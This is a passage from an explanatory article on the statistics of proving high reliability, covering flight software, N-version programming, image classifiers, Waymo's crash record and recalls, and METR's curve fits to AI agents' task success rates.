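Each repair therefore cuts the failure probability by about three-quarters. The line predicts that the seventh bug will appear about six times in 100,000 inputs. At ten inputs a second, a tester can check that prediction within a few hours.

Butler and Finelli then extend the line to a flight-control target, a failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, this allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But a developer has to find a bug before repairing it, and bug 23 would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, a wait of about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line holds perfectly, although the data end 17 repairs earlier.

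Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was about 70 times. The most troublesome faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most reliability growth models don't account for.

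Growth models still work well for modest targets. Developers can compare each model's earlier predictions with the failures that followed and learn which model to trust for that program, provided the tests resemble real use. They can repeat this check every month for one-month forecasts, but can never make it for a forecast of one failure in 100,000 years.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely defend a complete prior, but might be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that a small, carefully checked program contains no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement. Many priors are consistent with it, differing in how they spread the other 10% over possible failure rates. The method updates all of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections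 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for software that acts only on demand, such as a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

Suppose the program handles *k* demands without failing, and the assessor wants the probability that it will handle another *k*. The least favourable prior puts the whole 10% on a single failure probability *x*. A large *x* would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a tiny *x* would do little harm afterwards, so the worst value lies in between. Writing *u* for (1 − *x*)^*k*, the chance that a program with this flaw passes the test, the probability of another *k* clean demands is

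(0.9 + 0.1*u*²)/(0.9 + 0.1*u*).

This is lowest, at 97.4%, when *u* is about 0.49, which corresponds to an *x* of about 0.07% when *k* = 1,000. The assessor can therefore claim at least a 97.4% chance of another clean run of the same length.

The same calculation gives the other values below.

| Belief before the test | Chance of another *k* clean demands | Chance of another 10*k* |
|---|---|---|
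| Flat prior (not a worst case) | 50% | 9% |
| 50% sure of no faults | at least 82.8% | at least 59.6% |
| 90% sure of no faults | at least 97.4% | at least 92.7% |
| 99% sure of no faults | at least 99.7% | at least 99.3% |

These percentages are almost the same whether *k* is 100 or a million. A longer test supports a forecast over a longer future, but confidence in that forecast depends on the initial belief. With 90% belief that the program is fault-free, the worst case was already 90% before any test. A single failure reduces that worst case to zero, because the program then certainly has a fault and the assessor has assumed nothing about how often the fault causes failures. To claim anything after a failure, the assessor also needs evidence that limits the failure rate of a faulty program.

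Salako and Muhammad also measure how much more testing is needed when an assessor gives up an unjustified prior. With a uniform prior on the probability of failure, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 10^−6, between 10^−6 and 10^−4, and above 10^−4. Under the worst prior that fits these three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands. Assuming the exact shape of the uniform prior, for which an assessor may have no evidence, therefore reduces the number of tests required by about 42,000.

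### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

A very low failure rate can also be calculated by multiplying moderate ones. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's probability of failure would be about 10^−8 per hour. If all three versions always failed on the same inputs, that probability would be 0.36% per hour, more than 300,000 times higher.

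Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

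Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to share fewer than one.

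Some of the causes were ordinary human mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Littlewood and Strigini describe how programs can fail together even when their programmers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of these and never on the easy ones. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but the true rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

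Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the application they studied. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several faults that others shared. The result implies that the benefit of separate versions may be much smaller than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the main finding.

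Even if an experiment had found no shared failures, it would not have shown that versions of very reliable systems fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10^−8 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

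The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made programs easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, they share the same training, so there is little reason to expect their failures to be more independent than those in versions written by students at two universities.

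### Machine learning, one cell at a time

For a program that classifies images, the risk may vary greatly between kinds of input. Dong and colleagues define the reliability of such a classifier by the probability that it misclassifies a random input from its operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and combine the results:

probability of misclassification = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

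where *w*ᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell *i* and *e*ᵢ is the error rate within that cell.

Suppose a camera has to recognise traffic lights, and its designers use three very broad cells.

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Dusk | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Heavy rain at night | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |

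The total is 0.068%, and almost three quarters of it comes from rainy nights. If the camera moves to a wetter city where such nights make up 5% of inputs and daylight 86%, the total rises to 0.27%. The designers can calculate the new total without repeating any tests, as long as the error rates within the cells stay the same. They could not calculate it from a single overall failure rate.

Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells and estimate how often small changes to an input lead the classifier to a wrong label. Their method relies on the correct label staying the same within a cell. This should hold because, in real image datasets, pictures of different objects have been observed to be further apart than the changes that such tests usually make. They count agreement with the correct label rather than consistency, because a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly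 consistent.

They acknowledge several difficulties. Prior beliefs about learned systems are hard to justify, and without a prior, a tester needs a very large sample because there are so many possible images. Even a 28-by-28 grid of black or white pixels can form about 10^236 different images. Developers must also estimate the operational profile from a dataset, such as the training data, that may not match real use. They have to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, since reading a red light as green can kill someone, while the reverse mostly causes delay. Regulators also have no agreed practice for deciding how safe a learning system must be.

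The weights are a further problem, because if the dataset contains no rainy nights, the estimated profile will give them little or no weight and their 5% error rate will hardly affect the total. The method helps when known conditions become more or less frequent, but it does not reveal a stress condition that was left out of the model. Engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries share some of these concerns. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges in certifying machine learning.

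### Targets that remain testable

These limits also matter outside aviation, although few systems have to meet an airliner's target and testing works for many purposes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The table shows how long a failure-free run has to be, at 99% confidence.

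| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 per hour | 46,000 | 5.3 years | 19 days |
| 10^−5 per hour | 460,000 | 53 years | 6 months |
| 10^−7 per hour | 46 million | 5,300 years | 53 years |
| 10^−9 per hour | 4.6 billion | 526,000 years | 5,300 years |

A developer who can run many copies under realistic conditions can therefore demonstrate failure rates down to about 10^−5 per hour. Testing can demonstrate stricter targets for software that acts rarely, if each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to a target of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission takes about 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, compared with more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second.

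Under British guidance for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini describe it, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Testers can support that figure with about 46,000 failure-free demands, which take 32 days at one a minute. A plant that needs a lower risk must add a separate safeguard, and its engineers may multiply the two failure rates only if they have grounds to believe the safeguards fail independently.

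Heavy use can also make a modest safety goal require an extremely low failure rate. If a language model handles a million requests a day and its developer will accept one serious failure a year, the failure rate must be below about 2.7 × 10^−9 per request. To show this at 99% confidence, the developer would need about 1.7 billion responses without a serious failure.

Unlike the makers of a flight-control computer, the developer can run many copies of the model at once, so a test of that size is conceivable. Judging the responses is harder. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an output is correct can take much longer than producing it. In such a test, an automated judge that raised one false alarm per million responses would flag about 1,700 good responses for people to check.

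## Driverless car crash rates and the conditions they miss

Driverless cars avoid one difficulty of testing at scale, because a crash is easier to recognise than a bad answer from a language model. They still have to cover enormous distances, because human drivers cause very few deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove their safety by mileage alone.

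### Hundreds of millions of miles

Crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound of 3/*n* gives the distance that a fleet must drive without a death to match this rate:

*n* ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need at least 12.5 years, or about 274 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A single death during that time would increase the distance required.

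Showing an improvement takes much longer. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the true rate of the cars. For 95% confidence that the cars are better, and an 80% chance that the test succeeds if they are, Kalra and Paddock use

*n* = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))².

The number 1.645 sets the confidence level, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, *n* is about 11 billion miles. An improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles, because the gap between the two death rates is squared in the denominator.

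| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Match human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish their cars' safety by test driving before release. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees, provided that the cars and their use stay the same. Kalra and Paddock's calculations use mileage as the only evidence, but an assessor with other grounds for confidence could include those through conservative Bayesian inference.

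### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has gathered the miles with cars already in service. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were driving more than 4 million driverless miles a week, nearly ten times as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet.

Waymo's latest data cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo's cars had 3, since 58 − 3 = 55 and 3/58 is about 5.2%.

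Three crashes are too few to fix the average rate precisely. If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. If the true average for this distance were 8.77 crashes, a count of three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, a count of three or more would also occur only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the average runs from 0.62 to 8.77, and dividing by the benchmark's 58 crashes gives a ratio between 0.01 and 0.15. If the benchmark is right, Waymo's cars had between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

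| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |

This is strong evidence about injuries. Even if the true benchmark for serious crashes were half as high, the upper end of the interval would still be 0.30. The count of serious crashes could rise a little, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot get one. Two more would leave the reduction at 91%, with a lower limit of 80%.

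The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths. If all three were fatal, the bound would be 2.9. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and one crash can kill several people.

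Waymo may not need the billions of miles RAND estimated, though, if its death rate is far below the national rate. At the national rate, 578 million miles would produce an average of 6.3 deaths, with a 5% chance of two or fewer. If Waymo's true rate were 80% lower, that chance would be 87%. At 4 million miles a week, its fleet would reach 578 million miles about a year and a half after June 2026.

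### How Waymo builds the comparison

The expected counts come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, since the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. They also adjust for location, because some streets are more dangerous and robotaxis go where customers want to travel. The benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

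The human and driverless crash rates also have to use the same units. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, dividing one crash by 200 miles gives half the rate that either driver experienced. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human drivers. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

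People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing and raises the benchmark to include them. The interval in the table does not account for error in that assumption. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious crashes and airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

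The average human driver is an undemanding standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles compared driverless cars with newer human-driven vehicles, a harder standard, and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The location adjustment also can't account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

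Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and the company publishes the report numbers, miles driven and benchmark data for download. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has published three peer-reviewed papers on the method, including comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The larger comparison covers about a fifth of the current mileage, so peer review supports the method more directly than the latest results. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June release that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions.

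Even within these data, the reduction varies by crash type and city. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

### Recalls for school buses, floods and closed roads

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for faults in how its cars handled particular situations. A software recall can happen without cars returning to a garage, because US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even after fixing it. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explained this requirement when Waymo filed an earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates.

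The first of the five concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove off too early. The software included a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some stopped cars as blocking the bus, and they drove on.

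Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A television station in Atlanta also broadcast footage of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the investigation the regulator opened on 17 October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

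The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months later. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to check whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

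A query is not a finding of fault, and NHTSA has not made the total number of incidents public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Most of the incidents could also have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after it, for example, the monthly rate fell by roughly three quarters. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Even so, the later incidents suggest that the fix was incomplete or that something else was also causing the cars to pass buses.

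The next recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The company had no software fix ready and instead used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where all 3,791 cars could drive.

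In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

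By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed a recall on 19 November, but it still had no final remedy.

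Waymo filed another recall that day over how its cars respond to police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

### How a low average can hide a dangerous condition

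Most of these failures hardly affect Waymo's published crash rates. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone breaks a law that protects children but doesn't add to the crash count. The comparison also excludes freeway incidents. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the flood happened in San Antonio, which is not one of the five areas in the data.

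A dangerous condition can remain hidden even when every failure ends in a recorded crash. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, and one mile in 10,000 involves a condition its software handles badly.

| Conditions | Miles | Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Fleet's crashes | Human drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.99 million | 0.6 | 4 | 60 | 400 |
| Rare | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
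| All | 100 million | 0.65 | 4 | 65 | 400 |

The fleet is 50 times as dangerous as human drivers in the rare condition, yet has 84% fewer injury crashes overall. If it handled the rare condition perfectly, the reduction would be 85%. Nobody could detect this difference from the total, because a count of 65 would vary by about eight by chance.

The average would also change if the company expanded to a new city, just as the traffic-light camera's average changed in a wetter city. If the rare condition made up 1% of miles in the new city, the fleet would have 38% more injury crashes than human drivers.

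To expose the problem, testers need to divide the number of failures in the condition by the number of times the cars encountered it. Waymo's recall report gives 12 citations for passing school buses but not the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed at one bus in 20 or one in 20,000, or compare them with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall.

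Any experienced driver knows about stopped school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers directing traffic, so testers could have listed these conditions in advance. But a list would not have been enough, because some cars responded wrongly to hazards they had detected. The car in San Antonio detected the water, and the cars that passed school buses had first stopped or slowed for them. The school bus failures happened because two sensible rules conflicted, and testers have to search deliberately to find such conflicts before release.

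### Many software versions, one crash rate

The 271.3 million miles also combine many releases of Waymo's software, so the total describes a sequence of systems. If each release is safer than the one before, the pooled rate makes the current cars look worse than they are. But a release can also introduce a problem, as the school bus fault shows. That fault appeared in August 2025, so no number of correct stops by earlier versions could have revealed it.

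Waymo defends pooling by arguing that splitting the data makes each comparison less precise, and that safety researchers often combine versions, or even manufacturers, when they study a technology such as automatic braking. It also says its mileage has grown so fast that recent software dominates the total. Roughly 50 million of the 271.3 million miles date from April to June 2026. Waymo evaluates each new release separately against acceptance criteria before deploying it, and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

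Waymo's fleet is now large enough to allow some comparisons between a single software version and human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, a version in use for eight weeks would cover 32 million miles. Human drivers would have about 121 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, would have about 21. That would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the version had at least 75% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

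Human drivers would be expected to have only about seven serious crashes in the same period. Even if a release had none, the data would only support a claim of at least a 56% reduction, well short of the 95% in the pooled data. Deaths would be far too rare to compare, with about one expected from human drivers in every three such periods.

Separating the releases would not have revealed the school bus fault either, because it caused no crashes. To find it, Waymo would have had to compare how the old and new versions behaved at school buses, and a rise in school bus events did lead its engineers to the cause.

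### What each measure is for

Someone concerned with public health can reply that the fleet-wide rate is still the right measure, because an injury matters equally in a flood or on a dry street, and an average counts each condition in proportion to the harm it causes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same miles. The company also cites a RAND modelling study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Keeping the cars off the road until they can handle every rare condition would allow some injuries that they could have prevented.

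This argument is sound when the question is whether people in these five areas were hurt less often than they would have been with human drivers on the same streets. A city deciding whether to let the existing service continue has good reason to rely on the fleet-wide rate. But the city cannot use that rate to determine whether the cars will stop for its school buses, and the rate is of little use for judging safety on freeways or in snow, which the data do not cover.

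Regulators can use a failure rate for one condition to decide the narrower question of whether the cars should drive in that condition now. California's regulator treated freeways separately when it barred Waymo from them but left its service on city streets in place. The drawback of such a limit depends on how much driving it removes. In the example above, keeping the fleet out of the rare condition would give up 10,000 of its 100 million miles and prevent five of its 65 injury crashes. Human drivers covering those miles instead would have about 0.1 injury crashes, so a public health official who cared only about the total would want the restriction too.

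## Two curves fitted to AI agents' success rates

Safety researchers can compare cars by their failures per mile. AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have no such obvious unit, because one request may need a single command and another a week of debugging. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. The fit to its results is one of the best-known reliability fits in AI, and it shows how much a claim of high reliability can depend on the choice of curve.

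### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get the length of each task. If a task has no reliable time, an expert estimates its length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

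METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

*h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length *t*, the odds of failure (failures per success) are (*t*/*h*)^*β*, so they equal 1 when *t* = *h* and rise by a factor of 10^*β* when a task is ten times as long. The curve is a falling S when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR chose it for its shape, not from any theory of why agents fail.

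METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose an agent has the same small chance *λ* of failing in each minute of task time, counted in human minutes. Its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is then about

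exp(−*λt*),

the same formula that Butler and Finelli used for flight-control software. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, equal to ln 2/*λ*, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord also suggested why success might fall this way. If a task is a chain of steps, and the agent can't recover from a failed step, every extra minute adds another chance to fail. This preliminary mechanistic explanation implies that an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes should do better on long tasks than the curve predicts.

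If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 estimates for the same model on the same suite, about 20 and 55 minutes. Their ratio is 0.36, which is higher than Ord predicted, while the original ratio was lower.

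### From 50% to 99% for one model

The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both numbers come from the logistic curve, so they are enough to recover its slope. At 80% success there is one failure for every four successes, which gives

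(27/289)^*β* = 1/4, so *β* = ln 4/ln(289/27) = 0.585.

At 99% success there is one failure for every 99 successes, and the horizon is

*t* = 289 × (1/99)^(1/0.585) = 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

A constant-failure-rate curve through the same 50% point has *λ* = ln 2/289 = 0.0024 per minute. Its 80% horizon is −ln 0.8/*λ* = 93 minutes, and its 99% horizon is −ln 0.99/*λ* = 4.2 minutes.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, logistic curve |
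|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4.2 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

A company that needs 99% reliability could therefore give the agent jobs of a few minutes if the constant-rate curve is right, but practically nothing if the logistic curve is right. The job lengths that the two curves allow differ by a factor of about 37, although both curves pass through the same 50% point.

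The 27-minute figure does not disprove the constant rate, which predicts 94% success at that length instead of 80%. The figure comes from the logistic curve, not from a test on 27-minute tasks. It also predates METR's correction of an error in its fitting method that had generally made 80% horizons too short.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if a bug makes one task in 100 impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 99% of the tasks.

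### Failure rates that only seem to fall

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found *k* to be significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

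The logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the two give different time horizons at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. A Weibull curve drawn through the two Opus 4.5 points above gives a 99% horizon of 2.5 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the logistic curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he accepts that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

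His conclusion about falling failure rates has another problem, which he had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 60 minutes on hard tasks and 1,200 minutes on easy ones, and half of the tasks at every length are hard. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to that figure predicts 29% success on four-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 47%, because nearly all of its successes at that length are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, even though it is constant within every task.

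METR's results contain this kind of mixture. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run of about a third and failed on every run of another third. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six runs of only one task in 64.

Success on real work also falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing 46% to 21%. Success also varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. Those tasks may also differ in length,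 but the spread is much wider than the gap between the two length bands, so the kind of work probably matters a great deal, and a curve based only on task length omits it.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that no logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 59%, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal at exactly double the length for any mixture of constant rates, if the mix is the same at every length. If the rate fell within tasks, the single task would have to be more than twice as long for the chances to be equal, and if the rate rose, it would have to be less than twice as long.

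Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model's result clearly showed a failure rate that falls within tasks. For the five most capable models in the older data, the 95% intervals pointed to a rising rate, as would happen if errors compound. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and neither assumption can be checked with METR's data. Zhao's paper is a preprint by a single author, who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics, so the finding of a rising rate needs confirmation. The conclusion that Hamilton's fits don't show an agent becoming safer as it goes along is more secure, because it follows from the mixture argument.

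### How much the tasks can settle

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and used the larger suite for most of the year. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. The expansion raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

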